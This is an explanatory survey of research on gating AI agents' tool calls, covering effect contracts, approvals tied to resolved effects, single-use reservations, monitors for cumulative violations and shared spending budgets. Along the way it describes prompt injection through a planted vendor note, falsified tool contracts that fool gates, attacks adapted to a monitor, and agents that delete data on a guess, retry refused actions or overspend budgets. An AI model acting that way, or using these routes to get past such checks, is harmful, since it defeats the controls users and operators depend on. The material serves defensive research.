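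Iyer and Babu simulated 100 tools, eight of which were high-risk targets. They assumed a worst-case agent that would follow any harmful instruction if the necessary tool was visible. They then falsified parts of each target's contract and measured how often the agent called that target.

| False part of the contract | Share of trials in which the agent called the tool |
|---|---|
| Risk label only | 25% |
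| Required authorization only | 25% |
| What the tool requires, only | 0% |
| What the tool produces, only | 0% |
| What the tool requires and what it produces | 100% |

This kind of gate depends much less on the risk label than one that goes straight to the label, because it first works out which tools the task needs. It hides the others, however safe their labels make them look. But false information about what a tool requires and produces can make the gate treat the tool as necessary, so a company using this kind of gate should put most of its checking into the declared requirements and effects.

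Iyer and Babu's remedy, ContractGuard, adds three checks. It confirms that a trusted party signed the contract, compares the contract with a trusted reference copy, and compares the tool's output with its declared effects when the tool runs. Iyer and Babu searched 256 combinations of false information for each target and found that some succeeded against the first two checks alone, but none succeeded against all three. Six commercially hosted models gave matching results in a smaller test, and the checks didn't block any tools with honest contracts.

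All of this depends on the reference copy being right. If the company forgot the invoices when it wrote the reference copy, comparing the contract with that copy wouldn't catch the mistake.

The third check could detect the mistake, but only after the tool had run. In the simulation, an effect is an entry in a list of facts, so ContractGuard can drop any entry that the contract didn't declare. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their simulation doesn't capture irreversible effects on the outside world. ContractGuard can't recall a sent email or restore deleted invoices, so the check comes too late to stop the first irreversible effect, though it can help prevent a second. Wei and Xiong recommend that when a call does something undeclared, the company should revoke the whole contract rather than just block that call. The gate would then refuse the next call to the same tool because it would have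 no valid contract.

### Stopping or allowing unknown calls

Even with good contracts, a gate won't be able to work out the effects of some calls. In Wei and Xiong's model, it refuses those calls. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows how this rule works in practice. LeanGuard checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The researchers proved that the software applies the policy exactly as written, but people still had to review the policy and the contracts because the proof doesn't show that either is right.

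For one set of tests, they used reviewed contracts for 199 tools in areas such as telecoms, travel and finance. Each contract specified which arguments a tool accepts and which effects a call would have. If LeanGuard couldn't determine a call's effects, it stopped the call. This happened 5,792 times with agents based on five Qwen models:

| Kind of call | Calls stopped because LeanGuard couldn't determine the effect |
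|---|---|
| General shell commands | 2,728 |
| Trades in finance | 1,143 |
| Changes to telecom records | 1,082 |
| Other | 839 |

Shell commands make up almost half of the total. The unclear calls also included orders to buy or sell at the market price, which don't specify how much money will change hands.

LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks, 12.5% instead of 53.1%. The researchers had given the agents permission to read data but not to change anything, so any task that required a change was likely to fail. Checks that stop calls when information is missing or unclear were a minor cause of the drop. They were the first obstacle in only 103 of the 1,918 legitimate tasks that agents completed without LeanGuard but failed with it.

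In telecoms, legitimate tasks rarely involved changes, and agents completed about 75% of them with or without LeanGuard. With LeanGuard, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Refusing unknown calls therefore interfered little with legitimate work in these tests, where most tools had a narrow purpose. It would probably interfere much more with a coding agent that does most of its work in a shell.

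In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard let through no call that changed anything. The harm came from the agent's replies to the user, such as one giving the wrong amount for a bill. Replies aren't tool calls, so they never reach the gate, and the second assumption of the soundness theorem fails.

A badly written rule can also allow an action because information is missing. Suppose a company allows an agent to delete any volume that isn't in production. If the lookup fails, the software may find no evidence that the volume is in production and allow the deletion. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by treating missing information as an error, which always leads to a refusal. Such a rule would have suited the PocketOS deletion, where the agent guessed that the volume belonged only to staging.

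Zhang and colleagues list four safe responses when a gate can't tell two cases apart: assume every possible effect will happen, ask for another decision, refuse, or contain the effects. Asking a person helps only if that person can find out more than the gate could. The request should state that the effect is unknown, since a bare command may look routine.

Containing the effects is often the most practical choice for shell commands. If a command runs in a sandbox with no network connection and only a copy of the project, the worst it can do is damage the copy. The gate then has a true contract for the command without having to analyze it, as long as the command can't escape the sandbox. Similarly, the company with the 412 inactive customers could allow the agent's unrecognized queries on an isolated copy of the database and refuse them on the live one.

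## Keeping an approval tied to the effect that was approved

A correct prediction can go out of date on a live database. Suppose the harness works out that the customer deletion will remove 412 accounts and their invoices, and the office manager approves it at noon. The agent has other work to finish first. At two o'clock, a colleague imports 3,488 customers from a shop the company has just bought, all with last-active dates from years ago. At three, the agent runs the approved query unchanged, and it now matches 3,900 accounts.

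*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, calls this problem stale consent. A call's effect changes between the time someone approves it and the time it runs. The scope of the manager's approval determines what can happen at three o'clock.

| What the manager approved | What the gate lets through at three o'clock |
|---|---|
| The tool, `run_sql` | Any query, including one that deletes every customer |
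| The arguments, meaning the exact text of the query | The deletion of all 3,900 accounts |
| The resolved effect, meaning 412 particular accounts and their invoices | Nothing beyond those accounts and invoices, so it stops the query |

An approved call can have a different effect from the one the reviewer approved if it leaves something for the service to fill in later. An email to `team@` goes to whoever is on the list when the agent sends it. A payment that doesn't name an account comes out of whichever account is the default that day. "Publish the latest draft" may publish a newer draft than the one the reviewer read.

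*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Each describes a flaw, since fixed, in which a user's approval didn't cover what the agent's software went on to do. In five of them, something changed after the approval. For example, a user could approve `sh ./script.sh` in OpenClaw, and the approval still applied after somebody rewrote the script. In the other twelve, the product did something the user had never approved, such as running a command with arguments that the prompt had hidden, without any change after the approval. The advisories don't measure how often these failures happen.

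### Approving the resolved effect

EffectGuard, the system in *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, wraps around an agent's tools and handles a risky call in three steps:

1. It does a dry run, which works out the call's effects without making them permanent. For the deletion, this gives the 412 accounts and their invoices.
2. It asks the person to approve those effects instead of the query.
3. Immediately before the call runs, it checks that the effects still fall within the approved ones. At three o'clock they don't, so the call can't go ahead on the noon approval.

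The researchers tested EffectGuard on 1,377 valid tool calls that language models proposed in four controlled settings. When the approval covered the tool, the session or the arguments, 7.8% of the proposals ended in an unsafe effect broader than the approved one, while none did with EffectGuard. The settings were artificial, so 7.8% is not an estimate of how often consent goes stale in ordinary work. The rate also depends on tool design, since tools that accept references such as queries and aliases gave far more opportunities for stale consent than tools that require concrete values.

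Snapshot locking, one of two simpler defenses the paper also tested, ties the approval to the state of the data at the time of approval. Like EffectGuard, it prevented every unsafe effect, but it also blocked calls whose effects hadn't broadened, which EffectGuard never did. In the customer database, a strict lock would cancel the noon approval if somebody later corrected a phone number.

The other defense resolves the arguments before asking, so that the manager approves a deletion of 412 listed account numbers. This protects the 3,488 imported customers. But resolving the arguments was possible in only 49.0% of the cases, and the defense still let unsafe effects through when an argument pointed to something that could change or when the service filled in a default. Similarly, if the bookkeeper adds an invoice to one of the 412 accounts at one o'clock, deleting the listed accounts deletes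 that invoice too. EffectGuard would catch this if its dry run lists individual invoices, because the new one wasn't among the approved effects.

A fixed list also goes wrong when a customer comes back. If one of the 412 logs in at one o'clock, the original query would skip that account, but the fixed list still includes it. A check on effects alone would allow the deletion, because deleting that account is one of the approved effects. Snapshot locking would stop it, because the customer's record has changed. The manager agreed to delete the account because it was inactive, so the approval should include that condition as well as the list.

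### Deciding which changes cancel an approval

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long et al., 2026) compares ways of checking an action against changes made while the agent was planning it. In one example, an agent is about to publish a validated data snapshot. An audit note changes the snapshot's version number but leaves it fit to publish. A failed validation also changes the version number, but in that case the agent shouldn't publish.

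The researchers ran 16 kinds of operation on a PostgreSQL database and made a change just before each write. The second column covers 1,600 harmless changes per check. The third covers five hazards they deliberately left out of the declared safety conditions.

| Question the check asks | Harmless changes it blocked | Undeclared hazards it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 3 of 5 |
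| Has this record changed? | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| Do the declared safety conditions still hold? | 0% | 0 of 5 |

All three checks stopped every dangerous change that the declared conditions covered. Whether checking conditions is the best or the worst choice therefore depends on whether somebody has listed the right ones. One of the five missed hazards was an expired approval, which is easy to forget because expiry isn't a fact about the data. For a rare and serious action, a company may prefer to check for any change to the record, even though this causes unnecessary stops.

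The check also has to happen in the same step as the write. When the software checked first and wrote afterwards, and the researchers forced a change into the gap, 45.5% of all attempts ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. When changes arrived at random times, the figure never exceeded 0.2%. EffectGuard's check "immediately before execution" leaves the same gap, unless the service checks and writes in one step. For jobs with several steps, *Matoi* (2026) describes a prototype in which the receiving service repeats the comparison before each effect and stops at the first relevant mismatch.

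The harness, not the model, should supply the version number for the comparison. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had read. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, and the check passed. Across three models, this let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions.

Agents often don't notice by themselves that an approval no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro told agents that they could make a change only while their approval and its conditions still held, then withdrew the approval or altered a condition partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task with an unauthorized effect in 25 of 36 runs when it wasn't notified, but only once when it was. Explaining a refusal also helps. Small models tried the unsafe action again after 48.2% of refusals when Zheng and colleagues told them only that the version had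 changed, but after 1.6% when the refusal named the failed condition and gave its current value.

### Staying within an approval or matching it exactly

Let $A$ be the approved effects and $E$ the effects that the call actually has. EffectGuard requires the actual effects to stay within the approved ones:

$$E \subseteq A$$

EffectMatch, a system that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, designed for databases and online services, requires them to be the same:

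$$E = A$$

These invented cases show where the two tests differ.

| Approved effect | What the call would do | $E \subseteq A$ | $E = A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 412 accounts | Delete 411, because one customer has come back | Allow | Stop |
| Take $500 from one account and add it to another | Take the $500 and add it nowhere | Allow | Stop |
| Mark an invoice as paid | Mark it as paid and create a notification | Stop | Stop |
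| Refund $50 once | Refund $50 twice | Stop, if the test counts repeats | Stop |

The subset test suits effects that are acceptable separately. Deleting only 411 of the 412 accounts is fine, and asking the manager again would waste time. The test is dangerous for effects that are acceptable only together, such as the two halves of a transfer. Exact equality catches a missing half, but whoever sets the approved outcome has to include every routine side effect, or the gate will stop calls that everybody wanted. A company could reasonably use equality for transfers and the subset test for bulk deletions.

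EffectMatch compares multisets of effects, which record how many times each effect occurs. In a plain set, two identical refunds would count as one.

### Inspecting a change before it becomes permanent

A gate can only stop an unapproved effect if it sees the effect in time. Database transactions make this possible, because the database can still discard their changes until it commits them. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with invoice 4711. The application has approved one change, from "pending" to "paid". But the database also has a trigger, a rule that runs automatically, which adds a notification when the invoice changes. EffectMatch handles the update as follows:

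1. It ties the approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution. If somebody has put the vendor on a blocklist since the approval, the approval no longer applies.
2. It checks that it can either observe or block every route by which the command could leave a lasting change. If it finds a route it can't classify, it doesn't run the command.
3. It runs the update inside a transaction and keeps the transaction open. The command returns successfully.
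4. It reads audit records from inside the transaction, which show two writes, one to the invoice and one to the notifications table.
5. It compares the two writes with the one that the application approved, finds a mismatch and rolls back both. The invoice is still pending, and there is no notification.
6. It saves the rejection, so that no later process takes the successful return as permission to start work that depends on the payment.

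EffectMatch gives one of three verdicts. EXACT means the record of effects is complete and matches the approved effects. DIVERGED means the record is complete but the effects differ from those approved, as with invoice 4711. INDETERMINATE means EffectMatch can't establish whether the record is complete. Without this third verdict, a gap in the audit records could be mistaken for proof that nothing else happened.

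It's better not to keep a transaction open while waiting for a person's approval, because its locks hold up other work. For the customer deletion, the company could run the query in a transaction, record what it deletes, roll the transaction back and then ask the manager. After approval, it could run the query in a second transaction and keep it open only long enough to compare what the query deletes with the earlier record.

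The researchers tested EffectMatch by introducing errors such as missing writes, duplicate writes and altered values. The table counts only the runs in which the error would have left a wrong result.

| Tasks | Wrong results saved without EffectMatch | Wrong results saved with it | Correct runs it preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | 27 of 27 | 0 | 9 of 9 |
| 12 shopping, support and travel tasks | 117 of 117 | 0 | 36 of 36 |
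| 206 business tasks | 492 of 492 | 0 | 618 of 618 |

The first two rows give better evidence about approvals, because the researchers worked out the right outcome from each request before running anything. For the 206 tasks, they took the approved outcome from an earlier correct run, and a company wouldn't normally have such a run. Many of the errors were omissions, which a subset test would have let through. The check added about one millisecond to a typical simulated task. In a separate database test, checking the routes for lasting changes raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

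Another of their tests shows the limits of reviewing a call without seeing its effects. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 38 descriptions of proposed actions, each matching both a clean run and a run with a hidden extra effect. The model approved eight and withheld approval from 30, so it would have let through eight hidden effects and stopped 30 harmless runs. A human reviewer with the same descriptions couldn't have told the two kinds of run apart either.

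### One approval, at most one effect

Exact matching doesn't prevent duplicates by itself. Suppose a manager approves a $50 refund and the payment company makes it, but the confirmation gets lost. If the agent tries again, the customer gets a second $50, even though each refund matches the approval exactly. The approval has to cover only one refund, however many times the agent tries.

Even the most advanced agents often repeat an action when it is unclear whether the first attempt worked, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). Repeating an idempotent call, such as canceling an order, is harmless, but resending an email is not.

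A common protection is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request and return the original result instead of acting twice. But if the agent gives up on a delayed request and gets approval for a new one with a different key, both requests go through.

Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, address this by keeping the approval reserved until somebody knows what happened. Their example is an email about a reimbursement, with a fixed sender, recipient and attachment:

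1. The user signs a list of the exact effects that the agent may cause.
2. AID-Guard reserves one use of the approval and issues a permit that works once.
3. The component that holds the password for the email service claims the permit. The agent never has the password.
4. A commit check confirms that the request is still exactly the approved one and that the current state of the service still allows it. If somebody has swapped the attachment, the email doesn't go out.
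5. When the service confirms the result, AID-Guard closes the reservation. If the response is lost, the reservation stays in place and AID-Guard asks the service what happened.
6. It allows a replacement only if it has proof that the first request had no effect and the service will reject that request if it arrives late. The replacement inherits the original reservation.

If $\mathcal{E}(r)$ is the set of effects that belong to reservation $r$, including those of any replacement, the aim is

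$$|\mathcal{E}(r)| \leq 1$$

LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues, uses a similar reservation. It records each allowed call before the tool runs, so a single-use call can't run again while its outcome is unknown.

The guarantee depends on the outside service. In each of 30 trials with the test version of the payment service Stripe, Tong and colleagues canceled a payment, confirmed that Stripe rejected any later attempt to complete it, and then made exactly one replacement. Ten trials with the email service Resend also produced no duplicates. But Resend stores idempotency keys for 24 hours, so the protection against a late request lasts only that long.

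AID-Guard's strictest setting was expensive. On benign tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents that use tools, it had this effect:

| Model | Tasks completed without AID-Guard | Tasks completed with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41 of 48 | 20 of 48 | −43.8 percentage points |
| Qwen3 Max | 42 of 48 | 25 of 48 | −35.4 percentage points |

In return, the number of attacks that caused harm fell from eight to zero, out of 288 attempts. The list of approved effects came from the benchmark's reference solutions, and each entry allowed one call with exactly the arguments used in the solution. Of the 38 failures that AID-Guard seems to have added, 33 involved an approved tool with different arguments. An agent could therefore fail because it worded an acceptable email differently from the reference solution.

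Looser approvals recovered some of the loss. In a new run, DeepSeek completed 12 tasks under the strict setting and 22 when each entry allowed some variation in the arguments and up to three calls. Qwen's total rose from 17 to 26. Most of the gain came from allowing three calls instead of one. But DeepSeek's strict result fell from 20 to 12 between the two runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. None of the 864 attack attempts caused harm under any setting.

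Spotlighting, a much lighter defense that marks untrusted text in the model's prompt, matched AID-Guard against ordinary attacks on DeepSeek, allowing no harmful effects and keeping all 41 completed tasks. But when the researchers told Qwen to make the harmful calls itself, spotlighting let 29 of 44 attacks succeed, while AID-Guard let none through. AID-Guard's overhead is therefore easier to justify where a single bad payment would be serious than for everyday office work.

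### What an approval record should hold

A log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved, so a gate can't check an action against it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann et al., 2026) proposes a record that the software must check before it acts. The right-hand column applies this design to the customer deletion.

| What the record holds | For the customer deletion |
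|---|---|
| The evidence the reviewer saw | The 412 accounts, their invoices and the latest backup report |
| A hash, or digital fingerprint, of the approved item | A hash of the list of accounts and invoices |
| The version of the approval policy | The rule on bulk deletions as it read at noon |
| The state of the approval ledger | Which earlier approvals the company had on record |
| The reviewer, their credentials and the time | The office manager, with authority to approve deletions, at noon |

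Before an irreversible action, a component called the adapter checks four conditions. The agent's work must have passed through the required approval step. The decision must belong to the policy version and ledger state the system fixed when the work began. The item the action uses must match the approved hash. Any earlier decision the system reuses or automatic rule it applies must be valid. The adapter must also be the only component with the password for the action. Otherwise, an agent could bypass the check, as the PocketOS agent could with its token.

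For this design to prevent stale consent, the company has to hash the resolved effect and compare it with what the query is about to do. A hash of the deletion query's text would be the same at noon and at three o'clock, so the adapter would allow the deletion of 3,900 accounts. The ledger state wouldn't help, because it covers past approvals and not the customer database.

The gate must also check that all the facts belong to the same approval. Suppose the manager approves deleting 412 accounts at noon, approves deleting 3,900 at three, and then withdraws the second approval. A careless gate might check separately that the query has a live approval and that some approval matches the current number of accounts. The first approval would pass one check and the withdrawn approval would pass the other, even though nobody currently approves deleting 3,900 accounts. Santos-Grueiro gave a computer-checked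 proof that tying every fact to one approval prevents this mistake, provided that the services supplying the facts are honest and no two approvals share an identifier.

Bindschaedler and colleagues allow an old approval to be reused only if the policy is unchanged, the new case matches the old one on every recorded point, and the reviewer's credentials are still valid. They replayed past decisions to see how much work reuse might save, leaving out the credential check because their data had no credentials. Among 33,056 code changes proposed by AI agents, reuse would have avoided 0.9% of reviews, and the results almost never differed from the human decisions. Among 1,447 suggestions to writers, it would have avoided 72.0% of reviews, but 27.6% of all decisions would have differed from what the writer chose. A writer can accept a suggestion once and reject it the next time for reasons that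 aren't recorded. The researchers haven't compared the design with a working approval system.

An approval should also expire, because no list of conditions is complete. The manager may have changed their mind or learned something about these customers that isn't in the database. But expiry is crude, so it works best as a backup to the check on effects. A 24-hour limit wouldn't have stopped the deletion at three o'clock, and a five-minute limit would block a job that the manager had approved for that night.

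Expiry matters more when one service keeps the approvals and another makes the change, since the second service may not learn of a withdrawal in time. Santos-Grueiro addresses this with a single-use reservation that expires after a time $\tau$. If each service's clock is within $\epsilon$ of the correct time, the reservation can be used no later than $\tau + 2\epsilon$ after the approval service issues it. With clocks accurate to one second, a five-minute reservation could be used up to five minutes and two seconds after it is issued, even if the manager has withdrawn the approval by then.

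### Services with no dry run or rollback

Many services offer neither a dry run nor a transaction that the company can hold open. For these services, if the company controls every route to the service and the service recognizes repeated requests, EffectMatch builds the request itself from the approved effects, so the agent can't add anything. It then reads back the result. If the company lacks that control, EffectMatch can only restrict the requests that pass through it and look for evidence afterwards. In both cases, it can stop dependent work but can't undo the effect.

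In a test on GitHub, the researchers separately changed a discussion thread's title after an update to the thread. By reading the thread back, EffectMatch detected the mismatch in all 40 runs and blocked the next step, but the wrong title stayed in place.

The harness can also delay outgoing calls. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that can hold them until the agent's work is ready to commit. If the agent abandons the work, the held call never runs, so there is nothing to undo. Holding a call gives the company more time to cancel it, but doesn't show what the service will do once it receives the call.

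The company can reduce the uncertainty by leaving less for the service to decide. For example, the harness can look up the addresses on the `team@` list, show them to the reviewer and send the email to exactly those addresses instead of to the list. If the service still decides part of the effect, the reviewer can approve the widest effect in the tool's effect contract or refuse the call.

If a response is lost and the service can't report whether the request took effect or guarantee to reject it later, AID-Guard leaves the approval "uncertain and charged" and allows neither a retry nor a replacement. If the service is a bank, for example, someone has to find out from it whether the payment went through before the agent can try again.

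## Harm that builds up over several permitted steps

A series of calls can produce a result that nobody approved, even when each call does exactly what was approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to email the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

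The paper calls a violation local if a reviewer can detect it from the proposed call and its arguments alone, such as emailing the invoices to a prohibited recipient. A violation is cumulative if steps that each look permitted together produce a forbidden result. A reviewer can recognize a cumulative violation only by connecting the proposed call to earlier steps.

In the invoice case, a reviewer who opened `report.csv` would see the raw rows. But inspecting what an agent sends isn't always enough. If an agent sends a supplier a target price, the number looks the same whether it came from a public price list or a rival supplier's confidential bid, so the reviewer would also need to know its source.

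### Tracking where a file came from

The researchers built a monitor that keeps track of this in four steps:

1. A recorder logs every call the agent makes, with its arguments and observed effects. It never relies on the agent's own description of its work.
2. A tracker notes which files came from which data and who has gained access to them.
3. Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect of that action and the steps behind it. In the invoice case, a file built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor.
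4. The monitor compares this effect with the user's original instructions and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown.

The second step depends on a rule about lineage. Let $\mathcal{L}(z)$ be the recorded ancestry of a file $z$, meaning all the data it may draw on. If the agent writes a new file $z'$ from the inputs $z_1$ to $z_k$, then

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

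The new file inherits the ancestry of everything used to make it. If the agent later merges `report.csv` into a larger file, the larger file's ancestry still includes the raw rows. The rule is deliberately cautious, since it applies even when the agent copies nothing sensitive from an input file.

In the invoice case, ancestry alone can't distinguish correct totals from copied data, because both come from the raw rows. A gate that became stricter once the agent had read sensitive data would have the same problem. The monitor therefore also has to use the recorded operation, which shows whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

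The monitor first checks whether the lineage record is complete. If it isn't, the verdict is "unknown", which serves the same purpose as EffectMatch's INDETERMINATE.

### How reviewers used the evidence

The researchers also designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows the monitor's findings to the reviewer. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. Directly above the buttons, it states the combined consequence, which in this case begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The statement links to the recorded events that support it. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer must compare the consequence with the restriction.

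Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, tested this screen against three others, with each person using only one. Each made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about requests that violated the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 | 16.3 seconds |
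| The exact arguments as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around a stated consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The last two rows are the fairest test of the ledger because the two groups differed only in how the screen organized the same information.

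That last difference amounts to ten decisions, and they aren't independent. Only 20 people used each screen, so one careless person could shift the result by approving several unsafe requests. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, which under their model has a 95% probability of containing the true difference, runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger probably helped, but the data are compatible with no effect. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

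The ledger made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps; reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. The researchers suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. This is a significant weakness because people most need help with long chains. Across 12-step workflows more generally, however, reviewers gave fewer unsafe approvals with the ledger, at 13 of 60 compared with 20 of 60.

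### Testing the monitor without a reviewer

The user study assumed that the consequence statements were correct. Another experiment tested whether the monitor could detect violations itself, running two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, through 24 attack scenarios and 24 matching harmless ones, five times each. In one setting the software approved every action, and in the other it blocked any action that the monitor classified as a violation or unknown.

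With Llama, blocking reduced the number of runs with an unauthorized effect from 52 of 120 to 6. With Qwen, the number fell from 58 to 7. Blocking also reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed, from 104 of 120 to 100 with Llama and from 110 to 106 with Qwen. Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no further calls to a language model.

The researchers then removed parts of the monitor one at a time in tests with Llama. They also tested the monitor against attacks adapted to it, and with a recorder that missed some events.

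| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected | False alarms | Runs with an unsafe effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 | 5 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Without links between files and their sources | 48 of 80 | 6 of 120 | 18 of 120 |
| Without the running record of earlier steps | 16 of 80 | 3 of 120 | 31 of 120 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 of 80 | 15 of 120 | 27 of 120 |
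| Complete, against adapted attacks | 60 of 80 | 5 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Complete, with some events missing | 51 of 80 | 8 of 120 | 8 of 120 |

Removing the record of earlier steps hurt the monitor's performance most, because it left little more than the current call to evaluate. Removing the user's restriction reduced detection and tripled false alarms. A generic warning that an action is sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for the user's specific restriction.

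The last row shows the value of a separate "unknown" verdict. Detection fell sharply when events were missing, but unsafe effects barely rose because the gate also blocked "unknown" cases. As a result, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks finished. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person instead of blocking them silently.

These results come from scripted scenarios and assume a recorder that the attacker can't alter. An ordinary company uses many outside services that don't report their effects, so its monitor would return "unknown" more often.

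### Amounts that add up

A cumulative violation can happen without an attacker. Suppose a company requires approval for any refund over $100, and its agent issues ten refunds of $50. None of them needs approval, so the company pays out $500 without anyone reviewing it. Lowering the limit to $40 would catch these refunds but not twenty refunds of $25.

The company needs a second limit on the running total. If it allows $200 of unapproved refunds per day, the ten refunds go as follows:

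| Refund | Day's total if the agent pays it | $100 limit per refund | $200 limit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50 | Allow | Allow |
| Second | $100 | Allow | Allow |
| Third | $150 | Allow | Allow |
| Fourth | $200 | Allow | Allow |
| Fifth | $250 | Allow | Ask a person |

The approval request for the fifth refund should give the new total and list the four earlier refunds, because a request that mentioned only a $50 refund would look routine.

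Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Compositional Policy Violations*. Three $90 purchases are each under a $100 limit, but together they exceed a $250 daily cap that no step in the process checks. Kurady and colleagues argue that the right repair depends on where the number changes. Here the company has to add a check on the total. In other cases a check exists but runs too early. For example, an insurer's software refers applicants with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. An applicant passes at $210,000, a later document adds a $75,000 claim, and the software issues a quote without checking again.

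The steps before a gate can also change the count it checks. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer escalates any application with at least three serious irregularities. An application arrives with four. One program corrects an address, another removes a claim as a duplicate, and another classifies a discrepancy in floor area as minor. That leaves one, so nobody escalates the application. Each decision is defensible, but together they in effect waive the manager's review, which none of the programs had the authority to do. The gate should recount the irregularities from the original documents, which is possible only if the earlier programs kept what they removed. These worked examples show how such failures happen, but not how often.

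Even a simple total depends on which actions are counted together. A limit per customer misses a customer with two accounts, while a limit across all customers may interrupt the agent on any busy day. A limit per task is easy to evade because, as Wei and Xiong point out, if every task gets a fresh budget of $B$, splitting a goal into $n$ tasks raises the limit to $nB$. An agent that issued the ten refunds as five tasks, each with a budget of $200, would never have to ask for approval. Wei and Xiong recommend a rolling budget that covers all tasks done for the same person or organization.

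The same approach works for information. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. Without a guard, the agent broke the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task, there were still 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure prevented all violations and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An agent based on Gemma-4 never broke the limit, even without a guard. Per-action checks have the same gap for every model, but how often that gap leads to harm depends on the model.

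### Reserving money before spending it

A running total can still fail if two agents act at once. Suppose the company's agents have paid out $150 of the $200 daily budget. Two agents check the total at the same moment, each finds $50 left, and each issues a $50 refund. The total is now $250, although both checks were correct when they ran.

To prevent this, each agent's harness must reserve the money in a shared ledger before paying. The ledger checks the limit and records the reservation in one indivisible step. If $S$ is the amount already spent, $R$ the amount reserved, $x$ the new request and $B$ the budget, the ledger accepts the request only if

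$$S + R + x \leq B$$

The first agent's request brings the sum to exactly $200, so the ledger accepts it and $R$ becomes $50. The second request would bring the sum to $250, so the ledger rejects it, even though the first refund hasn't gone out yet.

Wei and Xiong prove that spending under this rule never exceeds the budget, however many agents share it. The sum $S + R$ starts within the budget, and no reservation can push it over the limit. When a payment completes, its amount moves from $R$ to $S$, which leaves the sum unchanged. The proof assumes the accounting is honest and the ledger counts each payment once, even if an agent retries it. The gate has to refuse a payment if it can't reach the ledger.

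Without reservations, the overspending can be large. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a proposed set of rules for purchases by agents, considers a seller whose potential refunds are capped at $100,000 and already total $90,000. If a hundred offers of $1,000 each pass the check before the software records any of them, potential refunds can reach $190,000. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested the same kind of failure with agents sharing a budget for AI usage. The agents overspent in all 30 trials without proper locking, but never with a correctly locked counter. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding usage budgets in practice, from public reports about 21 software frameworks. These cases show that the problem recurs, but not how often, because Khan searched specifically for overruns.

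*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested whether it is enough to tell agents how much of a shared limit is left. Each team had three agents that could run 20 commands between them.

| How the team handled the limit | Runs that exceeded 20 commands |
|---|---|
| No shared control | 5 of 5 |
| The agents could see the live count | 4 of 5 |
| The harness refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Each role that ran commands had a fixed share, 14 for one and 6 for the other | 0 of 5 |

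Seeing the count reduced the median from 70 commands to 29, but it didn't keep the teams within the limit. Five runs of one task with one model can't show how often other agents would exceed a limit. The two zeros are more dependable because the harness blocked further commands instead of relying on the agents to stop.

Fixed shares are simpler than a shared ledger because each agent needs to know only its own spending. But if the company gives two agents $100 each, each must stop at $100 even when the other has spent nothing.

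An earlier version of Heng's guard made no difference because it counted entries in an internal record, not the 22 to 67 shell commands that the teams ran. A company would make the same mistake if it totaled only the calls to a tool named `issue_refund` when its agents could also issue refunds through the payment company's website.

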